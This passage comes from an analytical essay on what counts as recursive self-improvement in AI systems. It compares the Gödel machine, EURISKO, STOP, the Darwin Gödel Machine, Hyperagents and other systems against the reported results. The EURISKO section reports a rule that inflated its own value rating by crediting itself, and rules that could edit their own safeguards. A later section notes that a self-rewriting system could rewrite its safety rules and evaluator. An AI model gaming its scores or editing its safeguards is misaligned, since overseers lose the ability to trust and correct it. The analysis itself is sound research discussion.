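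The agent improves the meta-skill by applying these steps to the meta-skill itself. It scores each version by how much task skills improve over their starting versions when the agent revises them with it. It then uses the version it selects to make the next revision. The language model and the scoring stay fixed.

The main test used 83 tasks:

| Skills given to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
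| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Produced with the original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| Produced with the self-revised meta-skill | 60.7% |

Of the 15.2 points gained over having no skills, 10.4 came from the original meta-skill and 4.8 from self-revision. After self-revision, pass rates rose by 24 points in mathematics, which had only five tasks, but fell by about three to five points in cybersecurity, science and industrial systems. Tao and colleagues attribute the gains to a stricter standard of evidence in the revised meta-skill, which accepts a fix only if a trial shows progress on the original failure, not merely because the new skill mentions that failure.

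This is good evidence that the revised meta-skill is better at improving task skills, because both meta-skills started from the same task skills and could try at most four revisions of each. It doesn't show that the revised meta-skill is also better at revising *meta-skills*, which is the purpose of applying it to itself. Testing that would require having both versions revise the same third meta-skill, then comparing the task skills that the two resulting meta-skills produce.

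Revising the meta-skill cost about as much as improving 11 task skills. The revision needs doing only once, so spread across all 83 task skills, it added less than 15% to the cost of improving each one.

### What each answer would include

Requiring infinitely many levels would exclude every system here. The other requirements divide them like this, if the learner is whatever does the tasks, including any scaffold:

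| System | Learning procedure changes | Improver changes too | Improvers work on themselves or each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No | No | No |
| Gradient descent with a self-adjusting step size | Yes | No | No |
| Tower of three optimizers | Yes | Yes | No |
| FreeEvolve | Yes | No | No |
| MetaRSI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Metaⁿ | Arguably | Only if its records count as part of the improver | No |
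| Metz and colleagues' optimizers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skill∞ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two changing levels is the most sensible minimum. Requiring self-application seems too strict, because it would exclude MetaRSI even if its improver got better every round, and requiring only a new learning procedure seems too lax, because it would admit a self-adjusting step size. However, the two-level minimum still admits the tower of three optimizers and excludes FreeEvolve, whose skill would count as an improver if the scaffold weren't part of the learner. The minimum therefore works better alongside a same-start test, which measures how much better the later improver is, regardless of how many levels lie above it.

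## Whether a system must be able to rewrite all of itself

Skill∞ can revise the instructions it uses to revise instructions, but it can't change its scoring or the language model that follows those instructions. It would not qualify under a strict definition, which counts self-improvement as recursive only if the improving procedure can change every part of itself. The argument for this definition is that any part a system can't change may eventually limit how much it can improve.

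Whether a system can rewrite all of itself depends on what counts as part of the system. Few people would deny that a program's self-improvement is recursive just because the program can't rewire its processor. The Gödel machine is a good test case because its design specifies what it can and can't rewrite.

### How a Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the machine as starting with two programs. A problem solver acts in the environment and earns rewards. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for proofs about the whole machine, including the proof searcher.

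The searcher works from a set of axioms. They describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and costs, what the designers know about the environment, and the rules for reasoning under uncertainty. They also define a utility function, which is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the state of the machine, including its software, Env is the state of the environment, t is the current time, and T is the end of the machine's life. A rewrite then happens as follows:

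1. The proof searcher comes up with a program that would rewrite the machine's software.
2. It tries to prove the *target theorem*, which is that running this program at a stated future time t₁ has a higher utility than not running it then.
3. A checker confirms that the proof is valid and that t₁ has not yet passed.
4. The machine runs the program, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

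A machine that doesn't run the program at t₁ keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The theorem therefore compares a rewrite with everything the machine might do instead, including later rewrites.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 days left and earns 10 points a day. One rewrite would delete the proof searcher and use the freed computing time to earn 12 points a day, or 12,000 in total. If the machine keeps the searcher, it will find another rewrite after 100 days that earns 15 points a day, for a total of 1,000 + 13,500 = 14,500 points. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, and a machine with correct axioms can't prove it, even though the rewrite would raise its earnings immediately.

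This is also why one proof covers all the higher levels. A better proof searcher is valuable only because of the rewards that its later rewrites bring in, and the utility function already counts those. So when a rewrite changes the proof searcher, the machine does not need another proof that the new searcher finds better rewrites, then another about the rewrites of that searcher, and so on.

### What the Gödel machine takes as given

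A Gödel machine can't rewrite its hardware, its clock or the part of its memory that receives input, and its rewards come from outside. It can rewrite the text of its axioms, but only after proving from the current axioms that doing so is worthwhile. Schmidhuber's optimality result assumes that the axioms are consistent and that the designers can express the utility function formally. If the axioms are consistent but describe the environment wrongly, the machine could validly prove from them that a harmful rewrite is worthwhile.

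So even the purest example of self-reference has parts it can't rewrite. A defender of the strict definition could reply that the rewards and hardware aren't part of the improving procedure. That is plausible for the hardware, but less so for the rewards, because they help determine which rewrites the machine can justify.

The optimality result also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything. If the searcher never finds the proof needed for a rewrite, the machine will keep running its original software and never improve, even though it is able to rewrite all of it.

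### Two programs that worked on themselves and stalled

Self-reference isn't enough for recursive self-improvement. The simplest example is an optimizing compiler, to which Yudkowsky compared the most limited stage of self-improvement. Suppose a slow version of such a compiler, written in the language it compiles, takes ten minutes to compile a large project. When the programmer runs it on its own source code, the resulting version needs only six minutes. Running this version on the same source code produces the same six-minute compiler again, because it runs faster than the slow one but finds the same optimizations.

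A defender of the strict definition could fairly object that the compiler can't redesign itself. It takes its own code as input, but it can't change its method of optimizing.

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, is a harder case. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as a rule for choosing which ideas to explore next. It stored these rules in the same format as the concepts it studied, so its rules could create and modify other rules, including the ones that did the modifying. EURISKO helped Lenat win national tournaments of the space-fleet game Traveller in 1981 and 1982. In his 1983 paper on the program, Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40%.

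*Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), by Lenat and John Seely Brown, describes problems that arose because EURISKO could change its own rules. One new rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible value rating because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable discovery. Safeguards were hard to build because the rules could edit those too, so the programmers eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it. Another rule was to delete all machine-made rules on the grounds that they were terrible, but it happened to be one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

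EURISKO's gains ran out anyway. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum later argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that the program's lack of knowledge about the world had limited it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. On either account, EURISKO could change its own rules but lacked the knowledge to keep improving them. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed papers on recursive self-improvement, likewise warn that an editable improver isn't necessarily a better one.

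### Improving a copy, a successor or one part

Full self-rewriting also doesn't seem necessary. Even programs that can rewrite all their code have trouble rewriting the part that is running, because a bad edit can stop them halfway through. In the solution Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe, the program stores the new version of its core as inactive data, then passes control to it, and the new core overwrites the old one. This amounts to building a successor and handing over to it. If that counts as recursive, it would be strange to exclude a program that hands over to a better successor in a separate folder.

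An improver can also get better when only part of it changes. Suppose a coding agent improves itself by diagnosing a failure and then writing a fix. It diagnoses 40% of failures correctly and writes a working fix for half of those, so it repairs 20% of failures. Its designers have locked the part that writes fixes. If the agent improves its diagnosis to 80% accuracy, it will repair 40% of failures. It will then be twice as good at improving itself, and a same-start test would detect the gain.

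The locked part still limits the agent, which can never repair more than half of its failures, however good its diagnosis becomes. The requirement that a system be able to rewrite all of itself is therefore better understood as a condition for removing limits than for recursion.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps the variants that do well on benchmarks, but it cannot edit the component that reads its code and past results and writes an instruction about what to improve. According to Zhang and colleagues, whose *Hyperagents* makes this component editable, keeping it fixed creates a bottleneck, but the Darwin Gödel Machine can still get better at improving itself. This works if its tasks require the same skills as editing its own code, which is plausible for a coding agent but less so for one that writes poetry.

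### The introspection-threshold argument

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang make the most developed case that a system needs complete access to itself. They start from John von Neumann's observation that a machine below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above that level can build machines at least as complex as itself. They propose a similar threshold for self-improvement, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. They call this ability *introspection*, and conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts out with it.

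They first show that such a program is possible. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, says that for any computable rule f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). The rule they choose is

f = M ∘ V ∘ S,

where S simulates a program for a limited number of steps, V evaluates the result, and M modifies the program's code accordingly. The theorem then guarantees that some program does all of this to its own code. Running it produces a modified successor, which can do the same in turn.

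The argument that introspection is *necessary* is separate. It concerns a finite system that can make any edit to any part of its own code and still has this ability afterwards:

- One possible edit changes nothing. To produce the resulting program, the system must be able to write out all of its own code.
- A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else. The system must therefore store a description from which it can rebuild its code, along with something that reads the description.

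The proof explicitly assumes that the system is self-contained, so nobody supplies it with its own code, and that it works out each edit itself, which rules out random mutations and edits by outsiders.

But the argument assumes a system that can already rewrite everything, and shows what such a system would have to contain. It doesn't show that a system must be able to rewrite everything before its improver can get better. The theorem doesn't cover the agent with the locked fix-writer, whose improver still gets better.

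The step about the empty edit is also doubtful, because it assumes that the system writes out each successor in full. A program that edits its code in place can replace one line without being able to reproduce the rest.

The premise of self-containment also excludes a lot. An ordinary coding agent can read its own source files with help from the operating system. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that a system that gets its code from outside doesn't need to store its own description, but they say such a system is not autonomous. That seems too strict, because the agent still decides what to change even though the operating system supplies the file.

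The requirement would be very hard for today's language models to meet. Gödel Agent, for example, rewrites the code around its model but not the model. A model's weights are also far too large to fit in the text it can read at once. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think this may help explain why self-improvement loops tend to level off after a few rounds. But loops can also level off because their evaluators are unreliable or because they have already fixed the easy errors.

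Some evidence goes against a strict reading of the threshold. In the same-start test on MetaRSI, the updated improver beat the original, although neither had the complete self-access that the theory requires. The test doesn't refute the conjecture, though, because it showed only one gain, not a sustained series.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove two results which show that complete access gives a system more options but no guaranteed way to identify the good ones. The first is that a program with the introspective design can reach any other program through a series of self-edits. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so the reachable programs include useless ones. The second is that no procedure can decide for every possible rewrite whether it is an improvement. This follows from Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what arbitrary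 programs compute.

Complete access also creates a safety risk. A system that can rewrite all of its code can rewrite any safety rule in that code, as well as the evaluator that enforces the rule. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that a guaranteed limit has to be one the system cannot change. EURISKO's programmers came to much the same conclusion when they locked part of its code.

### Whether the improver has to be inside the agent

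A weaker requirement is that the improving mechanism be part of the agent, even if the agent can't rewrite all of it. *Generalized Agent Iteration* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal framework that covers both ordinary repeated improvement and recursive self-improvement. As Luo and colleagues summarize it, the framework separates the two by whether the improving mechanism is inside the agent.

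In AIDE², a human-engineered agent edited the research agent from outside, so the editor didn't benefit if the research agent got better at programming. *RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for self-improving agents, has a setting that removes this separation. The model and scaffold being improved also act as the improver, so each accepted successor produces the next update. The improver can change the model, the scaffold or both, but the services for training and evaluation remain external.

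Putting the improver inside the agent makes it possible for improvements to the agent to improve the improver too, but doesn't ensure that they will. Suppose Weco's engineers had copied their editor into the research agent's folder and locked it against changes. The improver would then have been inside the agent, but the run would have gone exactly as it did.

Whether a system contains its own improver also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If two agents keep improving each other, each agent's improver is outside it, but the pair taken as one system contains both improvers. Redrawing the boundary doesn't change the process, so it would be odd if it made the process recursive. Luo and colleagues' criterion avoids this problem because it depends on whether the improver learns from past revisions, not on where the improver is.

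The framework is more helpful on the related question of whether an agent's goals can drift. Luo and colleagues say it ties this possibility to whether the standard for evaluating the agent is grounded outside the agent. An agent can contain its own improver and still be evaluated against an outside standard.

### Whether the evaluator must be editable too

If a system must be able to rewrite every part of its improving procedure, it must presumably be able to rewrite the evaluator, which determines which changes are kept. There are practical reasons to allow this. A fixed test stops being useful once every candidate passes it, and a system may learn to exploit the test's flaws. Some tasks, such as writing scientific papers, may have no automatic test.

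When the evaluator changes, old and new scores are no longer comparable. Suppose an agent writes 50 proofs and a lenient grader accepts 40 of them. The system then switches to a stricter grader, which accepts 28 of 50 proofs by a newer agent. According to the stored scores, the older agent is ahead by 80% to 56%. But if the stricter grader would have accepted only 20 of the older agent's proofs, the newer agent is better. Conversely, a system that adopts a more lenient grader will seem to improve even if its work stays the same.

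Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a system that deals with this problem. Despite the name, it relies on test scores instead of proofs. It keeps an archive of program versions, each containing agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge them, and a meta-agent that edits all of these, including itself. The search is divided into periods called epochs:

- During an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the work of a given kind, so the scores are comparable.
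- Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on examples that people have already judged, such as graded proofs.
- At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the replacement test, which by default uses only the human-judged examples.
- After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents and their work, and regrades old work only when the search returns to it.

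Erasing the scores makes a large difference. In a control run that kept them, replacing the evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

The system can therefore edit the evaluator, but not the human judgments or the code that runs the scoring. Similarly, in *Verify by Doing* (2026), the agent and evaluator both revise their instructions while working on a task, but the rules for accepting changes stay fixed. Neither system meets the strict requirement, because each still has a fixed standard, though it now applies to the evaluators or the changes to them rather than to the agents.

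#### What the changing evaluator achieved

In one experiment on writing papers, Iacob and colleagues kept the reviewer fixed as a control. The writer eventually got all 75 of its validation papers accepted, so the reviewer could no longer distinguish better versions from worse ones. On papers with known accept-or-reject decisions, the fixed reviewer was right 78% of the time, compared with 95% for the reviewer from the full system. The 95% figure has a margin of error of about ten points, but the result is still good evidence that a fixed evaluator can become a bottleneck.

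The coding results are easier to interpret because fixed tests decide whether the code works. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, the system added an evolving code reviewer to these tests. The best resulting coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best coder from a search with a fixed evaluator. There were only 28 held-out tasks, so the difference is two tasks. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the difference was three tasks out of 166.

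For mathematical proofs, the result depends on who does the grading. Iacob and colleagues had three AI graders score proofs of 20 Olympiad problems from 0 to 7. One of the three had evolved alongside the system's own prover. They compared this prover with one that people had designed for Olympiad problems and one from a search with a fixed evaluator:

| Prover | Average with all three graders | Average without the system's own grader |
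|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 4.33 | 4.03 |
| Designed by people | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Search with a fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 3.60 |

The system's prover ranks first when the panel includes the system's own grader, and is about level with the human-designed prover when that grader is left out. The standard errors for the full panel are about 0.4 points, so neither comparison shows a real difference between the two provers.

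The disagreement is clearer in the share of proofs given full marks. The system's own grader gave full marks to 60% of its prover's proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of the proofs by the human-designed prover. The higher share from the system's grader could reflect bias, since the prover had evolved to score well with versions of that grader. But the grader also matched human grades better than the other two on a separate set of proofs, so it may have correctly given full marks to proofs that the others underrated. People would have to grade the new proofs to find out.

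These experiments compare finished agents, so they don't show whether the meta-agent became better at making improvements. Chen and colleagues distinguish changes to the evaluator from changes to the improver, and a system can make either without the other. An editable evaluator may help a system keep improving when a fixed test is no longer useful, but a definition of recursive self-improvement doesn't need to require one.

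## Which lasting changes count as changes to the improver

If a system doesn't have to be able to rewrite all of itself, it may be enough that it keeps a change and that the change alters how it makes its next improvement. Niu and colleagues made this the defining test in their September 2026 survey, so they treat FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to write better and better programs, only as forerunners of recursive self-improvement. Both systems keep the programs they find, but their rules for proposing and selecting programs stay largely fixed.

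Two other definitions are similar. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires a system to help modify itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version for later improvement. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) also requires the kept changes to improve how the system generates, evaluates or implements later improvements.

For a change to make a system better at improving itself, four things have to be true:

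- The system keeps the change until a later round of improvement.
- The improver uses the change in that round.
- The improver produces better improvements because of it.
- The change came from the system, not from an outside designer.

Niu and colleagues' question covers only the first two. The other two matter in hard cases, most of which can arise in one hypothetical example. A script trains a company's spam filter, and every Monday a language-model agent edits the script to fix the filter's latest mistakes. The filter is the learner, the script is the learning procedure, and the agent is the improver.

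### A trick that the agent forgets

One Monday, the agent discovers that a quick trial on 500 messages rules out most bad edits in a minute, while a full test takes an hour. It uses this trick all day. That night the program clears the agent's working memory, and the next Monday the agent goes back to running full tests. The company still has the script from the first Monday, which may be better because of the trick, but the improver is no better than before.

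*Compile Once, Run Cheap* makes this distinction for its robot skills. *In-session* improvement is all the writing, testing and revising the model does before it delivers a skill. *Cross-session* improvement happens when a new session inherits the skill and the test records of its earlier versions. The paper counts only cross-session improvement as self-improvement.

The end of a session isn't always the right cutoff, though. If the agent revised and replaced the script 20 times that Monday, a trick from the third revision could have helped with the remaining 17. Han and colleagues define a round as an opportunity to gather experience and propose updates, and let its length depend on the experiment. The trick was a lasting change to the improver if each revision is a round, even though it lasted less than a day, but not if each Monday is a round.

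### A note about which repairs failed

Now suppose the agent keeps a file of failed repairs. One note records that giving short messages double weight made the filter worse.

The improver in Zhang and colleagues' Hyperagents began keeping notes like this without being told to. In one run, it was improving an agent that predicts whether a conference will accept a paper. Version 66 of that agent was right 52% of the time, down from 61% for version 64, and it predicted acceptance for 94% of the papers. The improver noted that an earlier change had overcorrected, then wrote stricter grounds for rejection into the next version.

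An unread note has no effect, but one that the improver reads changes what it tries next, which seems to satisfy the weak requirement. The tabu search in Qu and Lu's experiment would satisfy it too, because each entry in its tabu list lasts into later trials and changes what the search tries. Yet hardly anyone would say that a search becomes a better improver whenever it crosses off an option, since it is running its procedure rather than revising it.

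Under R1, Luo and colleagues' test on unfamiliar failures, a longer file could still make the agent a better improver, but most tabu entries wouldn't help. The note about short messages won't help with a wave of fake invoices if it only stops the agent from repeating one edit. It might help if the agent also recorded why the edit failed, for example because customers write short messages too. The agent could then check whether its fix for fake invoices blocks mail from customers.

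A general lesson can reasonably be counted as a change to the improver because it can improve the next search, whereas crossing off an option helps to finish the current one.

It can be hard to tell which kind of help a system is getting. Luo and colleagues describe HARBOR, which designs training for simulated robots and stores lessons from earlier rounds. With those lessons, it took 30 minutes instead of four hours to redesign the reward for stacking three cubes. But the task was the same, so HARBOR may have reused an old solution without getting better at designing rewards.

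Notes that an agent keeps can also be useless or harmful. In one Minecraft test that Luo and colleagues cite, experience from related tasks lowered an agent's success rate at the stone-tool stage from 15% to 5%. In another study, a self-modifying agent used its past changes to predict how each new change would turn out. Researchers compared it on coding tasks with a version whose predictor they had frozen, and the results were consistent with no difference. Both agents kept something and used it, so they satisfy the weak requirement, but neither result shows a better improver.

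### A larger budget

Suppose each edit has a 5% chance of fixing the filter's latest problem. An agent that can test ten edits will find a fix about 40% of the time. If the company lets it test 50, it will find one about 92% of the time. The larger budget is a lasting change that makes the next improvement more likely, but the agent is no better at writing edits.

Extra computation is sometimes called recursion. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) introduces "In-Context RSI", which uses more computation to refine an answer in steps, without training the model. The full system also trains the model, so some of its gains can last. With equal computation per answer, the full system beat the strongest of the rival methods that sample many answers and take the most common one. This is evidence that the system uses computation well, but a fixed method of refining and training could produce the same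 result.

*Dalek* cites a study in which systems that automatically revised their scaffolds did not consistently outperform systems that just spent more computation on each task, when both had the same budget and feedback.

The case is less clear if the system gets more out of its own budget. Suppose the agent rewrites the test to take 12 minutes instead of an hour, so the company can run five times as many tests for the same money. If the agent can use the faster test on other filters too, it will outperform its earlier version given equal computing time, but not given an equal number of tests. Computing time seems the better measure here, because it is what the company pays for.

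A system can also learn to use a fixed computation budget better. Niu and colleagues describe models that learn when to reason for longer and how much computation to use on a problem. If an improver learns this from its own searches and keeps what it learns, the improver has changed, even with the same budget.

### A new model supplied by people

The company might also replace the language model inside the agent with a newer one. The agent keeps the new model, uses it in every later round, and probably writes better scripts. Without the condition about where a change came from, any program would count as recursively self-improving if engineers upgraded its improver every year.

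A better model can make a large difference. *Dalek* reports that when STOP's improvement program worked on its own code, average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. However, *RSI-Env* found that stronger improvers from outside the system did not consistently produce better results, so a new model may fail the third condition as well as the fourth.

In another *RSI-Env* experiment, the system made the new model itself. An agent that scored 82% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, revised its scaffold and reached 85%. The revised agent then wrote 48 training examples and used them to train its model, which raised the score to 88%. The scores don't show whether the revised scaffold led to better training examples, because the agent might have written equally good ones with the original.

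People and systems often both contribute. AURA, another system that Luo and colleagues discuss, writes training plans for simulated robots and stores past plans, results and human feedback in a database. With the database, 99% of its plans ran, compared with 38% without it. This comparison doesn't show how much AURA learned from its own attempts and how much from people.

Whether a change came from inside the system also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the company trained its next model on the agent's records, Niu and colleagues would attribute the change to a separate training process, not to the agent in use. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) instead treats the whole process of AI research and development, which can include human researchers, as the system, so the new model would come from inside it.

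### An improver that a fixed recipe trains

Suppose the company records each repair the agent tries and its result, and fine-tunes the agent's model on these records once a month. Such an improver can still meet Luo and colleagues' R1, even though people wrote the fine-tuning recipe and it never changes.

The source of the lessons matters more here than the source of the recipe. The recipe determines how the agent learns, but the lessons come from its own repairs. If the company used the same recipe to train the agent on 10,000 repairs by human engineers, the agent might improve even more, but its new knowledge would come from outside.

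*Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces an improver of this kind, called SpecRSI. It has three trained parts. One writes edits to an agent, another chooses between making more edits and running more tests, and the third predicts how much confirmed improvement each choice will bring. All three stay unchanged during a search. After several searches from the same starting agent, a fixed rule trains them on the complete records, including the failed and unfinished work.

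SpecRSI can restore the original agent at the start of a new round while keeping the improver's training, so earlier and later improvers can start from the same agent. Luo and colleagues report that the updated improver added 6.9 percentage points to one starting agent, while the original improver added 5.7. The difference is modest, and the study didn't match training costs in all of its comparisons. Still, this comparison is the right kind of evidence for a change to the improver, and it doesn't require the improver to rewrite the rule that trains it.

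### Getting better at self-modification by accident

An improver can also get better when nobody is trying to improve it. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for their scores on coding tasks, and those agents edit their own code. Suppose an agent gives itself a tool that replaces a single line of a file instead of rewriting the whole file. The agent then makes fewer mistakes when fixing other people's programs, so the system is more likely to choose it as a parent. It also makes fewer mistakes the next time it edits its own code.

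Zhang and colleagues describe this as an alignment between the evaluation task and the skills that self-modification requires. The change still meets all four conditions if the tool improves the agent's later edits, even though the system selected the agent for something else.

Even in coding, skill at the task only partly aligns with skill at self-improvement, because writing a change correctly takes a different skill from working out which change is worth making. Luo and colleagues cite results from a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, in which an agent's own benchmark score was only a weak guide to the quality of its self-modified descendants (correlations of 0.27 to 0.44). A score that pooled the descendants' results was a better guide (0.63 to 0.78). Selecting for coding skill therefore favors better improvers, but not very reliably.

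For an agent that writes poetry, the alignment between skill at the task and skill at self-modification mostly disappears. Suppose the agent adds advice about meter to its instructions. Its poems improve and it passes the test, but the advice doesn't help it find faults in its own code. It might even get worse at self-modification. If it deleted its file-editing tool to make room for more sample poems, its score could rise while editing itself became harder. Selecting for good poems wouldn't prevent this, at least until the damage showed up in later generations.

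Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they moved agents to a new task. They customized the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand for reviewing papers and designing rewards for simulated robots, and its agents got better at both. They then gave these agents 50 rounds to produce a better grader of mathematical solutions, but the median gain was zero. The agents had improved at their tasks without becoming better improvers in general, though the machine's fixed way of writing instructions may also have been poorly suited to the new task.

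Agents from Hyperagents, which can edit the part that makes the changes, did much better. Zhang and colleagues separated that part, the meta agent, from the task agent, the part that does the tasks, and moved each one alone. The table shows the median gain in grading accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the meta agent stayed fixed for 50 rounds:

| | Original task agent | Task agent from earlier runs |
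|---|---|---|
| Original meta agent | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent from earlier runs | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The first column is a same-start test, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The original task agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the 0.62 came from fixing the format. But the original meta agent also had 50 rounds to fix it, and usually failed.

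### What the weak and strong requirements get wrong

The table below compares three requirements. The weak one uses only Niu and colleagues' question, the middle one adds the other two conditions, and the strong one is the ability to rewrite every part of the improving procedure.

| Case | Weak | All four conditions | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trick that the agent loses before the next round | No | No | No |
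| A new entry in a tabu list | Yes | Not if it helps only the current search | No |
| A larger budget or new model from people | Yes | No | No |
| An improver trained on its own repairs by a fixed recipe | Yes | Yes, if its later repairs are better | No |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes, if its agents get better at self-modification | No |
| A program that can rewrite all of itself but never does | No | No | Yes |

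The weak requirement is too broad. It admits harmful notes as well as useful ones, and upgrades that the system had no part in. The strong requirement is both too broad and too narrow, since it admits a program that never improves and excludes an improver that gets better every month under a fixed training recipe.

The weak requirement's mistakes are also easier to correct. Researchers can find out where a change came from, and a same-start test can show whether it helped. Such a test wouldn't correct the strong requirement's mistakes, because that requirement concerns only what a system can edit.

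Some trivial cases still meet all four conditions. The spam-filter agent would qualify if it learned to skip one pointless test and saved a minute every Monday. Whether a gain that small matters depends on how much it adds to later rounds, which none of the four conditions measures.

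## What tests of self-rewriting systems have found

The four conditions are easier to judge on real systems than on a hypothetical spam filter. Six systems built between 2023 and 2026 rewrite the code or instructions of an agent, and each has parts it can't change:

| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP (2023) | The program that improves other programs | The language model, the tasks and their scoring |
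| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The code of a coding agent, which also does the editing | The model, the tests, the choice of parents and the step that writes instructions |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) | The same kind of code | The model, the tests and a different rule for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents (2026) | The agent that does tasks and the one that makes changes | The model, the evaluator, the task data, the number of rounds and the choice of parents |
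| AIDE² (2026) | A research agent's search method, memory and way of choosing answers | The agent that edits it, the models, the budgets and the acceptance rule |
| MetaRSI (2026) | A model's data, scaffold and weights, and the instructions for changing them | The highest-level agent, the evaluator and the release rule |

### STOP

STOP, by Zelikman, Lorch, Mackey and Kalai, starts with a short program that improves other programs. This improver takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score.

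Before the improver can work on itself, STOP needs a way to score improvers. Let D be a set of tasks, each with a scoring function u and a starting solution s, and let I(u, s) be the solution that improver I returns. The *meta-utility* of I is its average result over the tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s))

If an improver's solutions to three tasks score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its meta-utility is 0.6. STOP then runs the improver on its own source code, with meta-utility as the score:

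I₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Iₜ(û, Iₜ)

A new improver is therefore judged only by the solutions it produces. Some of the rewritten improvers used beam search, which develops several promising candidates at once, or genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good candidates.

Zelikman and colleagues ran a same-start test on the original improver and the self-improved one. Performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, and Chen and colleagues describe the result as mixed. Losses can build up because the improver produced in one round does the rewriting in the next, so one bad edit can spoil later ones.

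The result with GPT-4 is a gain on rung 4. Zelikman and colleagues still declined to call it full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changed. Their standard is close to the strict definition, which would also exclude the other systems here.

### The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, and the parent edits its own code, following an instruction from the fixed component described earlier. The new agent then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it works.

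Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents, but agents that already have many children are less likely to. Hyperagents uses a similar rule, which gives each agent the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is the agent's score, m is the average score of the three best agents, and n is how many working children it has. Suppose m is 0.6. An agent that scores 0.6 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores only 0.4 but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to try it next. This keeps the search from spending all its time on one family of agents.

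According to Zhang and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on a 50-task sample of the coding benchmark Polyglot from 14% to 38%, and its score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. In the original study, a frozen-improver control, in which the first agent made all the edits, made less progress than the run in which agents edited themselves.

So letting the editor change helped, but such a control can't replace a same-start test, and Chen and colleagues found no such test in the study. The machine's edits reach rung 4 because the same code does the tasks and makes the changes, but the evidence that the editor itself improved is indirect.

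The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents based on the performance of their whole line of descendants. Suppose agent A passes 60% of its tasks and its descendants average 55%, while agent B passes 50% and its descendants average 65%. A search based on each agent's own score would favor A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine favors B. The correlations in the previous section support judging agents by their descendants.

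An agent can have good descendants without being a good improver. B might be unusually good at editing code, or it might lack an obvious tool that any editor could have added for the same 15-point gain. B is the better parent for the search either way, but only a same-start test would show whether it is also the better improver.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's edits reach rung 4 for the same reason as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Its new rule for choosing parents doesn't count toward rung 4, because people wrote that rule and the machine can't revise it.

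### Hyperagents

Zhang and colleagues tested Hyperagents, whose meta agent can edit both itself and the task agent, on predicting whether conferences would accept papers and on writing reward functions for a simulated robot. They ran each version five times for 100 rounds. These are the median scores on tasks that played no part in the search:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
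| Initial agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Original meta agent does all the editing | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive, so each agent replaces the last | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better on both tasks than the frozen-improver control in the third row. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine wasn't statistically significant. As in mathematics grading, the initial agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.71 came from learning how to submit an answer.

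Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding, a task for which the Darwin Gödel Machine needs no adapting. Hyperagents' score rose from 14% to 34% on the same 50 Polyglot tasks, although its editing method was not designed for code.

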